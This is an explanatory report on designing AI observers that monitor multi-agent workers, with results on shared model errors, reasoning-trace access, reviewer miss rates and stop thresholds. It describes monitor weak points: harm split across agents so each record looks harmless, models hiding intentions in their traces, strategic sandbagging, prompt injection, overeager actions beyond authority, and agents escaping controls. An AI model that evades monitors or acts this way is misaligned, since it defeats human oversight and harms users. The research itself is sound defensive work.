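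*LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) compared a group of models with a single model judging its own work. Qwen3-235B wrote 12 candidate solutions to each problem. A jury of four models from different companies, including Qwen3-235B, then solved the problem without seeing the candidates, and its most common answer was used to pick one of them. Of 30 problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, 17 had at least one correct candidate, and the jury picked a correct one every time. Choosing the most common answer among Qwen's own 12 candidates worked for 11 problems. Letting a model score its own candidates worked for only nine, perhaps partly because of the bias towards its own work that Khullar and colleagues documented.

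With panel size and accuracy held equal, different models still beat repeated attempts by one model by 12.5 to 16.7 points on the same competition, so the advantage did not come only from adding stronger models. Liu concedes that a panel may not beat its strongest member when the members differ greatly in ability.

A more important reason not to expect gains this large from an observer is that it chooses between only two answers. A mathematics problem has many possible wrong answers, so two models that both fail will often give different ones, and the disagreement exposes the error. The four jurors never all gave the same wrong answer to a competition problem. They all gave the same wrong answer on 3 percent of a set of graduate science questions, often because they applied the same textbook convention, and on 14 percent of a broad multiple-choice test. An observer that must call a command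 "harmful" or "harmless" can be wrong about a harmful command in only one way, so it always agrees with the deployer when both are wrong.

The company could try to recover some of the jury's advantage by asking the observer for more than a verdict. For example, the observer could predict which records a command will change before it reads the deployer's account. If both models misunderstand the command, they might misunderstand it differently, and a mismatch between the prediction and the account would be a reason to pause. None of these experiments tested this design.

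The correlations from the four recent studies are easier to compare side by side:

| Study and task | Same model, asked again | Different models, same family | Different families |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu, problem solving | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| Scarinci and colleagues, product data | 0.53 | not reported | 0.34 |
| Kohli, sentence pairs | not reported | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| Gorbett and colleagues, true-or-false claims | not reported | 0.36 to 0.42 | 0.26 to 0.35 |

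The tasks differ, so only figures in the same row are comparable. Liu's row is the only complete one, and most of the drop in correlation there comes from switching to a different model, even one from the same family. If the deployer and the observer each erred on 10 percent of harmful commands, Liu's correlations imply that both would err on the same command 7.1 percent of the time if they were copies of the same model, 5.7 percent if they were different models from the same family, and 5.2 percent if they were from different families. On these figures, a company that can't use a second provider could get much of the available protection against shared errors by using another of provider A's models, though it would still lack the other benefits of provider independence.

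### From fixed questions to working agents

In all of these experiments the models answered fixed questions, and none watched an agent act. Gorbett and colleagues warn that errors may correlate more when one model judges another's output, but they did not test this. One possible reason is that the observer reads the deployer's plan and explanations, and a plausible but mistaken explanation could lead it into an error it would not have made alone. The averages may also be too optimistic because a capable deployer gets the easy cases right. The harmful commands it runs by mistake will mostly be hard to recognise, and Bishop's account predicts that failures will concentrate in hard cases.

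In most of these tests, though, both models had the same information. An observer with facts the deployer lacks may share fewer of its errors.

The formula covers only mistakes. If an agent knows that a command is harmful and runs it anyway, it hasn't made an error of judgment that the observer could share. Protection then depends on how often the observer recognises the harm, and a low correlation on factual questions is weak evidence of that.

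Because pairs of models vary widely, the company would do better to measure its own pair than to rely on an average. It could give both models the same few hundred recorded commands, including known harmful ones, and count how often both call a harmful command harmless. This would measure their shared error on commands like those its agents run.

Gorbett and colleagues also offer a partial check for cases where nobody knows the right answers. It uses pairs of opposite claims, such as "this command deletes customer records" and "this command deletes no customer records". Exactly one claim in each pair is true, so two models that both accept both claims share an error. On three of the datasets, 8 to 37 percent of the claims that two models both accepted in their direct verdicts were false, but the check could prove only 2 to 11 percent false. It cannot detect errors where both models accept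 the false claim and reject the true one, so an observer that shares the deployer's misunderstanding in this way gets the same result as one that is right.

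## What the observer is able to see

How much an observer catches depends on what it can read as well as on which errors it makes. The company can give its observer the messages between the workers, their tool calls and the logs of the machines they use. The observer could also use the workers' written reasoning and the numbers inside their models, but the company needs provider A for these, and provider A withholds most of both.

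### Messages and tool calls

Messages show what each worker asked for and what it reported back. The company can give the observer every message as long as it runs all the agents. If the planner hands a job to another firm's agent, the observer sees only the request and the reply. Because the agents write the messages themselves, a message is evidence only of what an agent reported, and the report may be wrong. For example, the coder may tell the deployer that the new address page has passed its tests without ever having run them.

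Tool calls are better evidence, because an agent mostly does damage through them. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) argues that a monitor should judge what the agent does, wherever the harmful idea came from. The idea may come from a user's request or from a prompt injection, an instruction that an attacker hides in material the agent reads, such as an email. In either case, the harm happens only if the agent acts on the instruction.

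If the observer gets its copy of the agent's tool calls from the program that carries them out, the agent can't easily misreport them. The call alone may still reveal little. If the deployer runs a script called "cleanup", the observer has to open the script to learn what it deletes. Descriptions written for people can also hide what a call does. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) gives the example of an approval screen that shows "Update customer record" when the agent is about to change a production database directly. An observer therefore needs the call itself and any files it refers to.

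### Records the agents cannot edit

If the coder can edit a log, the log is no more reliable than the coder's messages. *Safe AI Evaluation* (Lu, 2026) describes a safer arrangement for testing risky agents. Data on what the agents do, including their tool calls and network traffic, flows to a monitor over a one-way link, and the agents can't alter what the monitor stores. The agents also can't read the monitor's findings, which could reveal what the evaluators are watching for. In the example company, the database server and the network equipment would write the logs, and the workers' credentials would not give access to the log storage.

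Such logs show that a command deleted 40,000 rows, or that a server sent two gigabytes to an unfamiliar address. They rarely show why, and for encrypted traffic they show the destination and size but not the contents. They are most useful for checking other evidence. Lu recommends using an independently collected network record to confirm that a control blocked a test connection, and an observer could check the workers' reports in the same way. If the deployer reports changing one table and the database log shows three, that mismatch alone is a reason to warn someone.

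An administrator with access to the store could still alter old entries. Engineers often guard against this by saving a hash with each entry, a short fingerprint computed from that entry and the one before it. If someone later changes an entry, it no longer matches the hashes that follow. Hashes cannot reveal events that the system never recorded. Lu proposes a design for test environments but does not measure how well it works.

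### Reasoning traces and activations

A reasoning trace, the text in which a model works through a task before it acts, can reveal the model's purpose before any action does. If the deployer writes in its trace that a deletion needs approval but that it will go ahead anyway, the observer can step in before the deletion and can rule out that the deployer misunderstood the rule.

In *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026), monitors that saw only a model's "actions" did much worse than monitors that saw its reasoning or all its messages. These actions were final answers to questions, though, and in several examples a hint that had influenced a small model's answer appeared openly in its reasoning but not in the answer. An agent's tool calls usually give a monitor more evidence than a short answer does, so the gap may be smaller for working agents.

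The model writes its own reasoning trace, so it can shape what the trace reveals. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, credits OpenAI for not training its models against their reasoning traces, because such training could teach a model to conceal its intentions. Even so, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra controls its trace better than its predecessor did and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. A clean trace is becoming weaker evidence that a model has no harmful plan, although a trace that reveals such a plan is still strong evidence of one.

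Activations are the numbers that a model computes internally as it processes text. Nobody can read them directly, so researchers train probes, like those in Gorbett and colleagues' experiments, to detect one property at a time. Activations are probably harder for a model to shape than its messages, because it does not write them for a reader, but further training could make an old probe unreliable. Apollo Research (2026) argues that outside evaluators need access to activations because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it in its trace. Only whoever runs the model can supply its activations, so an observer at provider B monitoring provider A's model would need provider A's permission and probes built for that model.

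The company could get both kinds of evidence by running its workers on an open-weight model, one whose parameters the developer has published. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how to return the full reasoning of gpt-oss, its open-weight model, and notes that OpenAI's hosted models won't offer this for now. Workers running on an open-weight model might be less capable.

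### What the providers hand over

None of the three main providers gives ordinary customers the raw reasoning of its current hosted models. Anthropic's *Thinking*, Google's *Gemini thinking* and OpenAI's guide to reasoning models describe these terms as of autumn 2026:

| Provider | What a customer gets by default | What a customer can ask for | Form of the full reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude 5 and later | An empty field | A summary written by a different model | Encrypted |
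| OpenAI | No reasoning text | A summary, sometimes only after OpenAI has verified the customer's organisation | Encrypted or otherwise unreadable |
| Google, Gemini | The final output only | A summary, which may be empty | Encrypted |

Google's business customers also get summaries of the model's thinking, according to Google Cloud's *Thinking*, although the document's introduction mentions a view of "the full thinking process" in Google's web console.

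The encrypted copy lets the provider's own model resume its reasoning, but an observer outside the provider cannot read it. OpenAI removes the encrypted reasoning if a conversation moves to another organisation or model family, and describes this as one of its safeguards against distillation, in which a rival trains a model on another model's output. Anthropic says that summaries prevent misuse, and several of its recent models may refuse a request to write out their internal reasoning in the answer. Access was wider in October 2025, when Anthropic still returned the full reasoning of Claude Sonnet 3.7 and told customers who needed the full reasoning of Claude 4 models to contact its sales team.

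A summary is better than nothing, but provider A's software selects what goes into it. Anthropic says its summaries keep the key ideas, but an observer may need a minor remark that a summary might omit, such as the deployer's passing doubt about whether a table is a backup.

The company therefore has to weigh an observer at provider A, which can read everything, against one at provider B, which is more independent but sees less. If it chooses provider B, it still has whatever monitoring provider A already does, but it can't control what that monitoring flags. OpenAI, for example, monitors its internal use of GPT-6 Astra, including reasoning traces, and runs a parallel system on all external use of the model that involves tools.

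Provider A could also let an outsider read the traces. When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI gave it the raw reasoning through an ordinary API, so the obstacle is mainly commercial and legal. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its report. METR says the review did not change its conclusions, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion that relied on non-public information. METR's access was for a one-off evaluation of a model, while live monitoring of a customer's agents would need the same access every day.

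*The Incoherence of Reflexive AI Governance* (Sawaf, 2026) proposes making outside access a permanent part of the system. All traffic between the AI system and its users would pass through a "judgment layer", which would see each request before it reached the system and each response or action before it took effect. The AI system's operator would not build, host or maintain the layer, which would answer to another body and could apply rules written by governments. Sawaf points out that financial auditors, bank supervisors and drug regulators already combine independence with inside access.

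Sawaf accepts that serious oversight has to reach a model's internal reasoning, but the observer layer as described sees only a model's inputs and outputs, and Sawaf leaves the technical details to a later paper. The layer might also miss messages between the planner, coder and deployer agents, because those messages never reach a user. A company that runs its own agents can already supply most of what the layer would see. The proposal would help regulators more, because they now depend on what providers choose to report.

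### Harm split across agents

Suppose somebody asks the planner for two things: a file of customer addresses for a new delivery firm, and a web page with the latest product photos. The three workers then leave these records:

- The planner asks the coder to prepare the address file and the deployer to put the photo folder online.
- The coder saves the address file in a shared folder.
- The deployer makes that shared folder public, because the photos are in it.

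Each record looks like routine work. Only someone who reads the coder's and the deployer's records together can see that the customers' addresses are now on the internet. The records might look the same whether this was an accident or an intruder planned it and wrote both requests.

Pramod and colleagues describe the general case in an appendix on systems with several agents. An orchestrator, the agent that assigns the work, can split a harmful goal into requests that achieve it only in combination. An observer that reads each agent's record separately then has the same problem as one that reads a long conversation one message at a time. They propose merging the records chronologically, and they call the orchestrator's record the natural place to watch because it contains every request. In the example, however, the planner's record reveals the problem only if the coder states in its reply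 where it saved the file, so the observer would still need the tool calls. The recommendation is also untested, because each transcript in the benchmark follows a single agent.

*When Local Monitors Miss Compositional Harm* (2026) tests monitors that see one fragment at a time, varying how much evidence of an attack remains visible in each fragment. The monitors still worked on split attacks when a fragment contained something suspicious, but they did no better than chance when every fragment looked harmless. The study also shows that a test can overstate how well such monitors work. On one existing benchmark, a classifier that used only the length of each run scored an AUROC of 0.94. Its score fell to chance once harmful and harmless runs had the same length.

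Ordinary monitoring screens may not show the joined record. Nguyen and colleagues warn that when one agent's work triggers another's, each agent's view shows a different part of the tool chain and none shows all of it. A language model drafted their list of threats and an expert reviewed it, so the warning describes a plausible weakness, not an observed failure. The company could fix it by labeling every message, tool call and log entry with its run number.

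Joining the company's own records is not always enough. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026) examines harmful tasks split across several user accounts, each with a record that looks harmless. If those accounts belong to different customers, provider A may be the only party that can connect them. An observer at provider B sees only the records that one company sends it.

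### Privacy, delay and cost

To use an observer at provider B, the company has to send it the joined record, which may contain customers' addresses, unreleased code and passwords printed by a tool. The company can first replace names and addresses with placeholders, but if the filter replaced the whole contents of the address file, the observer could no longer tell that the deployer had published personal data. A contract can limit what the provider keeps, as OpenAI's Zero Data Retention arrangement does, but the data still leaves the company. Running an open-weight observer on the company's own machines avoids the transfer and can still provide model independence.

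Delay matters most if the observer has to approve each action. Gosmar and Dahl measured nine seconds per message for a small model on a laptop. At that rate, 200 tool calls would add half an hour to a run. A faster service would reduce the delay, but every call to provider B would still add some. Lu advises deciding in advance which actions need more than one assessment, and notes that in production a reviewer can read other records while the system keeps working within agreed limits. The company might make the deployer wait for the observer's approval before deleting or publishing anything, and let the observer read the rest in parallel.

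The running cost depends mainly on how often the observer rereads the record. Providers charge by the token, a short piece of text. Suppose a run contains 100 messages of 500 tokens each. An observer that reads each message once, on its own, reads 50,000 tokens. One that rereads the whole record after every new message reads about 2.5 million, or about 50 times as many. The cost of rereading grows with the square of the number of messages, as Pramod and colleagues point out. Rereading only at every tenth message reduces the total to 275,000 tokens. Asking the observer to reason step by step makes each written judgment 10 to 100 times as long, and providers charge for that text too. They also charge the company for its worker agents' reasoning, including the part that neither the company nor its observer can read.

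Sampling takes even less compute. If the observer reads a random tenth of the runs and a fault recurs in 20 runs, it has an 88 percent chance of reading at least one of them. However, it has a 90 percent chance of missing a disaster that occurs in only one run. The observer should sample whole runs rather than individual messages. If it read a random tenth of the messages in every run, it would have a 1 percent chance of seeing both the coder's save and the deployer's publication, compared with 10 percent if it read a random tenth of the runs.

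## What observers catch and what they miss

An observer with the right records still has to detect a problem, and do so before it causes harm. Most published tests measure only detection, by counting how many records a monitor correctly classifies as harmful or harmless. A benchmark from October 2026 also measures whether intervening helped.

### Replaying a run to see whether the observer helped

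*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) tested five models as supervisors of agents doing office work for a simulated online retailer. The agents were all small models. They calculated refunds for late deliveries, handled product recalls and recorded damaged stock. The jobs contained traps such as an outdated policy or a second customer with the same name. At the end of each run, a program compared the refunds, cancellations, stock levels and emails with the correct ones, so no model had to judge the result.

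Each supervisor read recorded runs one step at a time. Before each action the worker could not reverse, such as a refund or an email, the supervisor either let the action proceed or replaced it with a different one. It could replace only one action per run, and nobody told it whether the run would fail. On the ladder of powers, this is close to refusing one action, since no supervisor could pause or stop a run.

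The researchers measured the effect of each intervention by counterfactual replay. They restored the simulation to its exact state before the chosen step, carried out the supervisor's action, and let the original worker finish the job alone. They did this five times, then five more times with the worker's own action as a placebo. They needed the placebo because agents sometimes recover on a second attempt. When they restarted failed runs at random steps and changed nothing, 28 percent of the attempts succeeded.

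For a run in which the supervisor stepped in, the score was:

*net damage prevented = success rate with the intervention − success rate with the placebo − 5 points*

The test used 87 runs, of which 62 were heading for failure and 25 for success. A run in which the supervisor did nothing scored zero, and each intervention lost 5 points as a penalty for the interruption. Gemini 3.8 Flash, for example, raised the success rate by 45.5 points on the failing runs and 0.8 points on the others, an average of 32.7 over all 87. Deductions for its 61 interventions averaged 3.5 points per run, which left about 29.

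| Supervisor | Net damage prevented (points) | Gain on failing runs (points) | Failing runs in which it stepped in, of 62 | False alarms, of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 29.1 | 45.5 | 59 | 2 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 27.5 | 43.5 | 62 | 3 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 21.7 | 35.5 | 61 | 1 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 19.7 | 32.9 | 62 | 8 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 18.1 | 30.6 | 62 | 3 |

The supervisors intervened in nearly every failing run but raised the success rate by only 31 to 46 points. Detecting that a run needed help was apparently easier than correcting it. This is encouraging for an observer that can pause a run, because pausing doesn't require the right correction. But intervening in a failing run does not prove that the supervisor had found the mistake that made it fail, and a late pause would leave any earlier wrong refunds in place.

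GPT-6.1 Sol tended to step in early, and 81 percent of its interventions on failing runs made the worker read a document or record. The worker could still make the same mistake afterward. Stepping in early might have been an advantage if GPT-6.1 Sol had instead paused the run and called an engineer.

False alarms (interventions on runs that would have succeeded) did almost no damage in this test. GPT-6 Luna intervened in 8 of the 25 good runs, but the workers generally still finished those jobs. If the observers had been able to shut workers down, the same decisions by GPT-6 Luna would have wrongly stopped all 8 runs, while Claude Haiku 5.5 would have wrongly stopped only one.

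A fresh copy of the workers' model can be a good supervisor, even when that model produced most of the failures. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was the worker in 41 of the 62 failing runs, but as a supervisor it did about as well as the leader. It wrote far more text at each decision than most of the other supervisors, about 8,700 tokens against 1,000 for GPT-6.1 Sol, and the extra reasoning may have made up for some of the errors it shared with the workers.

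These results all come from one simulated business, where the workers were small models that made unintentional mistakes. Seven in ten runs would have failed without intervention, so a supervisor that intervened readily had few successful runs to disrupt.

### Reviewers in daily use

Two widely available products, auto mode in Anthropic's Claude Code and auto-review in OpenAI's coding agent Codex, already use a model instead of a person to approve or refuse an agent's actions. After a refusal, the agent usually looks for another way to do the job.

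In both Claude Code's auto mode and Codex's auto-review, the reviewer normally comes from the same company as the agent. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the reviewer was Claude Sonnet 4.6. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) names GPT-5.4 Thinking as the reviewer for Codex. If a user runs the agent on another of the company's models, the agent and reviewer are different models, but the same company still makes both.

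Their makers published these error rates:

| Measure | Auto mode | Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Overeager actions missed | 17% of 52 real cases | 9.7% of synthetic cases |
| Other harmful actions missed | 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic data leaks | 0.7% of synthetic prompt injections |
| Acceptable actions refused | 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls | 0.9% of real requests that users had approved |

In an overeager action, the agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user authorised, for instance by using a password it happened to find. The two columns can't be compared directly because the companies used different cases. Auto mode's 17 percent comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 9 and 30 percent. Auto-review's 0.9 percent only approximates a false-alarm rate, since users sometimes approve things they shouldn't.

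Anthropic's auto mode first makes a quick yes-or-no check, then reasons at length about whatever that check flags. The quick check alone missed 6.6 percent of the overeager actions and blocked 8.5 percent of harmless tool calls. Adding the second stage cut those false alarms to 0.4 percent but raised the misses to 17 percent. The reviewer's error rates thus depend heavily on how many interruptions its maker will tolerate, as well as on the model.

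In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger, such as a command that would overwrite shared work, but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. An instruction to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed code change), for example, does not authorise an agent to overwrite a repository's history. Telling both the agent and the reviewer exactly which actions need explicit approval would probably prevent more of these misses than switching to a reviewer from another provider.

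Auto mode's reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results its tools return. When Anthropic added the explanations and results, the reviewer did worse on the overeager cases, perhaps because the agent's explanations were persuasive. A version that saw only tool calls missed the fewest harmful actions, but it blocked actions that users had plainly asked for. A company that also wants to check reasoning traces may do best to give them to a separate monitor.

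The published rates also exclude actions the reviewer never sees. According to OpenAI's documentation, *Auto-review* evaluates only requests to cross a boundary, such as a request for network access. In the typical case that Trębacz and colleagues describe, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stay inside a restricted environment and run without review, and Auto-review approves 713 of the other 720. Claude Code also lets agents edit files inside the project without review. These edits are usually easy to undo, but they can introduce serious faults.

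Auto mode did much worse in a harsher test. besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises an experiment with 128 scenarios, which varied features such as how many objects a command could affect and how important the environment was. Auto mode let through 115 of 142 actions that exceeded the agent's authority, or 81 percent, and blocked 22 of 111 acceptable ones. Some of the misses were actions that auto mode doesn't send to its reviewer, but the miss rate was still 70 percent among the kinds it does send. This secondhand summary deserves less weight than Anthropic's own figures, but the gap between 17 and 81 percent shows how strongly a miss rate depends on the choice of cases.

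### Compared with a person clicking "approve"

A reviewer that misses many dangerous actions may still catch more than an inattentive user. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6 percent of the time, while auto mode blocked 89 percent of the same commands. Testers also became less careful as they worked, refusing about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5 percent after fifty or more requests.

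The testers would have added little as a second line of defence. Of the 116 commands that auto mode let through, they caught only six. They would have caught about 16 if their errors had been independent of auto mode's. Kohli found that people make more independent judges than models do, but Kohli's readers were paying attention to the question, while the testers were clicking through routine requests in an environment that wasn't theirs. If an observer called an engineer to look at one suspicious command, the engineer would probably do much better.

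Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Among those with manual approval, 6.3 percent contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so differences in their work could explain some of the gap.

Apollo Research, an outside tester, inserted synthetic attacks into real coding records and found weaknesses in auto mode that Anthropic had missed. Anthropic strengthened auto mode against the attacks that had succeeded, and Apollo tested it again, partly on attacks it had withheld from Anthropic. Across all the attacks, the miss rate fell from 12 to 7 percent.

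In a second outside test, which Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, prompt injections succeeded 19 percent of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol with full access and 5.8 percent with auto-review. None succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, but hardly any succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without auto mode either, so the Claude result is due more to the agents' own resistance than to the reviewer.

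### Laboratories monitoring their own agents

The laboratories also use models to monitor the agents their own staff run. Much of this monitoring happens only after the agent has acted.

Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, describes a monitor that ran on Claude Opus 4.5 and caught 91 percent of 187 synthetic attacks, all 37 in a second set and 98 percent of 46 in a third. The monitor also caught all five real records that staff had edited to include an attack.

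A harder test gave very different results. Axios reports that Anthropic ran its monitoring ten times on each of 40 specially designed simulated attacks. It caught eight every time, caught twelve only some of the time, and never caught the other twenty. Running the same monitor again would help with the twelve it sometimes caught. To catch attacks like the twenty it always missed, a company needs a monitor that differs in some relevant way, such as its model, its instructions or the records it reads.

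Even a perfect monitor can produce more warnings than people can read. The monitor that watched Opus 4.6 at Anthropic flagged about 10,000 cases a week. Another Claude model removed common false alarms, and a tool summarised the rest. A researcher then read the summaries and about 20 full transcripts. A serious case that the monitor flagged could therefore be lost at any of these later steps.

In its April 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, a model its staff used early that year, Anthropic describes two incidents in which the model inadvertently deleted large numbers of computing jobs. The first monitor flagged both, but later stages of the monitoring system did not bring either to the staff's attention. Anthropic thinks these stages focused too much on its most serious risk scenarios.

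The same report includes a small test of the later stages of monitoring. Staff placed five records of simulated attacks in a day of ordinary traffic, and the filtering system passed on four of them. If the first monitor catches 87 percent of harmful cases and the filter passes on 80 percent of those, a person sees only about 70 percent of harmful cases. Five records are far too few to give a reliable rate, but companies should measure the whole process, from the agent's action to a person seeing it.

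The first monitor, which ran on Claude Opus 4.6, did well in most of Anthropic's tests. The version then in use caught every synthetic transcript of dangerous or scheming behaviour, but only five of seven real transcripts that staff had selected for recklessness or security risk. It flagged about 1 percent of ordinary internal traffic.

The monitor did worse against a determined opponent. A METR staff member spent three weeks attacking the system, and the monitor caught almost none of the attempts that used the best strategy. An average catch rate can therefore be misleading if an agent or intruder can search for the monitor's weakest point. Anthropic thinks Mythos Preview is unlikely to find and reliably use such weaknesses without help.

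Live monitoring can also catch behaviour that pre-release tests miss. Anthropic trained one model to insert faults into code, but only in an unusual situation. An audit missed this because the auditors never created that situation. Monitoring caught the behaviour when it occurred. The company's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes extending its monitoring to most other internal uses of its frontier agents.

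### Why hindsight flatters a monitor

OpenAI has tested its newer monitoring on a real incident, in which AI agents escaped their intended controls and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Axios reports that OpenAI found its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach.

This is useful evidence that the agents' records contained warning signs and that the current system can recognise them, but much weaker evidence that the system would catch the next incident. OpenAI overhauled its response after studying this incident, so its engineers knew what behaviour to look for. A monitor that does very well on the incident that inspired it can still do poorly on one that develops differently.

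A test on one incident also doesn't show how often the monitor raises false alarms. A monitor that pages somebody every hour would have given ample warning of the breach, but the staff would have learned to ignore it long before. Even a day's warning does little good if the person on call dismisses it as another false alarm, so judging OpenAI's result requires knowing how often the same monitor pages people during ordinary weeks and how often they respond in time.

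*ReplayRCA* offers some direct evidence on hindsight, because four of its supervisors also examined the same 62 failing runs afterwards. In the hindsight test, the model saw the whole run, knew that it had failed, and could change any one step. GPT-6.1 Sol raised the success rate by 45 points in hindsight but only 31 points live. The other three models showed no clear difference. Hindsight tests therefore don't overstate every monitor's live performance equally, but a company that chose its observer by how well it explained past failures might have picked the weakest live supervisor in the test.

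Apollo's test of auto mode is a better model for companies to follow. Apollo kept some attacks secret until Anthropic had finished its changes, so Anthropic could not adjust the reviewer to fit them. Similarly, a company could set aside a few of its own past incidents, build the observer without them, and then run it on those incidents and several weeks of normal work. The company would learn how early the observer warned of each incident and how many other warnings it raised.

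### Work that an agent quietly leaves undone

Monitors are much better suited to spotting something in the record that should not be there than to noticing what is missing. Suppose the coder can complete half of its hard tasks, but on one kind, no harder than the rest, it secretly holds back and completes only 40 percent.

A single failure is then only 1.2 times as likely when the coder holds back as when it tries its best, so an observer that reads one failed task has very little evidence either way. The company would need nearly 400 tasks of each kind to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference with a standard statistical test. If the coder openly refused the work instead, an observer could see it at once.

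In its report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic wrote that it expected its own monitoring to catch most kinds of misaligned behaviour by a coding agent, except strategic sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs worse than it can.

Shutdown authority is of limited use against sandbagging because stopping an agent prevents a deletion but doesn't produce the work the agent failed to do.

Ordinary omissions are easier to handle if somebody has written down what the agent should produce. If the coder skips a security test, an observer that judges only the coder's actions will find nothing wrong, but one with a list of required steps can look for the test result and stop the deployer from continuing without it.

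### Which failures are easy and hard to detect

The results so far, together with the earlier evidence on harm split across agents, suggest a rough order of difficulty:

| Failure | How well observers detect it | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Open boundary violation: the deployer publishes a private folder | Usually well; reviewers caught 83 to 99 percent in their makers' tests | A clear record of what the user has authorised |
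| Wrong but plausible work: the coder applies an outdated refund policy | Often, if the observer can check the facts; the right correction is harder to find | The current policy and an independent check of the result |
| Slow drift: a small repair gradually becomes a redesign | Uncertain, and probably worse in long runs | Regular comparison with the original request |
| Omission: the coder skips a test or holds back effort | Poorly, unless the missing item is on a list | Required outputs, and comparisons across many similar tasks |
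| Harm visible only across agents: one saves customer data in a folder that another publishes | No better than chance if every separate record looks harmless | One joined record of the whole chain |

The evidence on drift is the most limited. In the closest test in Anthropic's April report, the monitor flagged 20 difficult cases 87 percent of the time when they appeared alone, but 63 percent of the time when they followed a very long stretch of harmless work. Auto mode blocked dangerous commands at the same rate regardless of session length, possibly because it reads a much shorter version of the record. Both tests involved attacks or commands that were harmful in themselves, whereas real drift may contain neither, because each step is a reasonable extension of the one before it.

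It can also become unclear who authorised an action when one agent passes work to another. In the second agent's record, the first agent's request looks like an instruction from the user, so everything it asks for appears to have permission. Auto mode therefore reviews the request when the first agent delegates the work, while it can still compare the request with what the user said. It then checks the second agent's full history before the results go back, in case something that agent read has changed its behaviour. If this second check finds a problem, auto mode still delivers the results but adds a warning, and the first agent has to decide how to respond.

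## When a warning should stop the agents

A company that lets its observer shut down agents has to decide in advance how strong a warning must be to trigger a shutdown. Most observers produce a score, and the simplest rule compares it with a fixed threshold. In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026), the monitor raises an alarm the first time a safety score drops below the threshold. The alarm can then halt the model, trigger a stronger checker or send the case to a person. Choosing the threshold is difficult because harmful runs are rare, so most alarms will be false even with a good observer.

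### Why most alarms are false

Suppose the company's agents complete 10,000 runs a day, of which 10 are harmful. The observer flags 90 percent of the harmful runs and 1 percent of the harmless ones. It raises 9 true alarms and about 100 false ones, so only about 8 percent of its alarms are true.

Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made this argument about systems that watch computer networks for intruders, and concluded that the false-alarm rate is what limits their performance. The same is true of the observer. If it caught all 10 harmful runs, the share of alarms that are real would rise only to 9 percent. If it still caught 9 but flagged only 0.1 percent of the harmless runs, that share would rise to 47 percent.

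Harmful runs may be much rarer than 1 in 1,000. AINews' *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks* reports about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity in tens of millions of runs by OpenAI's internal coding agents, and many of those alerts came from deliberate tests. The monitor may have missed some harmful runs, so these figures don't establish the true rate. If only 1 run in 10,000 were harmful, fewer than 1 percent of the alarms in the example would be real.

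*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* notes that acting on every signal is expensive, but a detector is useless if everyone ignores it. To decide whether to act on a signal, the company needs to estimate the cost of responding to a false alarm and the cost of ignoring a real breach.

### The cost threshold

Let p be the probability that a flagged run is harmful, C the cost of a false stop, and H the harm that a stop would avert. If the observer stops the run, the company loses C when the run was harmless, so the expected loss is (1 − p)·C. If the observer lets the run continue, the expected loss is p·H. Stopping is cheaper when p·H is greater than (1 − p)·C, which rearranges to:

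*stop when p > C / (C + H)*

Suppose a false stop costs $2,000 and a correct stop averts $200,000 of harm. Stopping is then worthwhile if the alarm's chance of being correct is above 2,000 / 202,000, or about 1 percent, so an alarm with an 8 percent chance justifies a stop. Over a day, stopping every flagged run would waste about $200,000 and avert $1.8 million of harm, even though more than nine in ten of the stops would be mistakes.

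The answer changes when stops are costly or the harm is small:

| Situation | Cost of a false stop | Harm averted | Threshold | Stop on an 8% alarm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The deployer may delete customer records | $2,000 | $200,000 | 1% | Yes |
| Same danger, but the stop would halt every agent on a busy day | $50,000 | $200,000 | 20% | No |
| The coder may publish wrong product details | $2,000 | $10,000 | 17% | No |

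Stopping on these alarms is worthwhile only if a correct stop prevents at least 11 times as much harm as a false stop causes. Only harm that the stop can still prevent counts. If the deployer has already deleted the records, stopping the run may prevent almost no harm, and then even an alarm that is certain to be correct is a weak reason to stop it.

The rule is well established. In *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, Elkan (2001) gives the general version for machine learning, which is to choose the answer with the lowest expected cost. In medicine, *The threshold model revisited* restates Pauker and Kassirer's model, in which a doctor should treat a patient if the probability of disease is above the point where treating and not treating have equal expected value.

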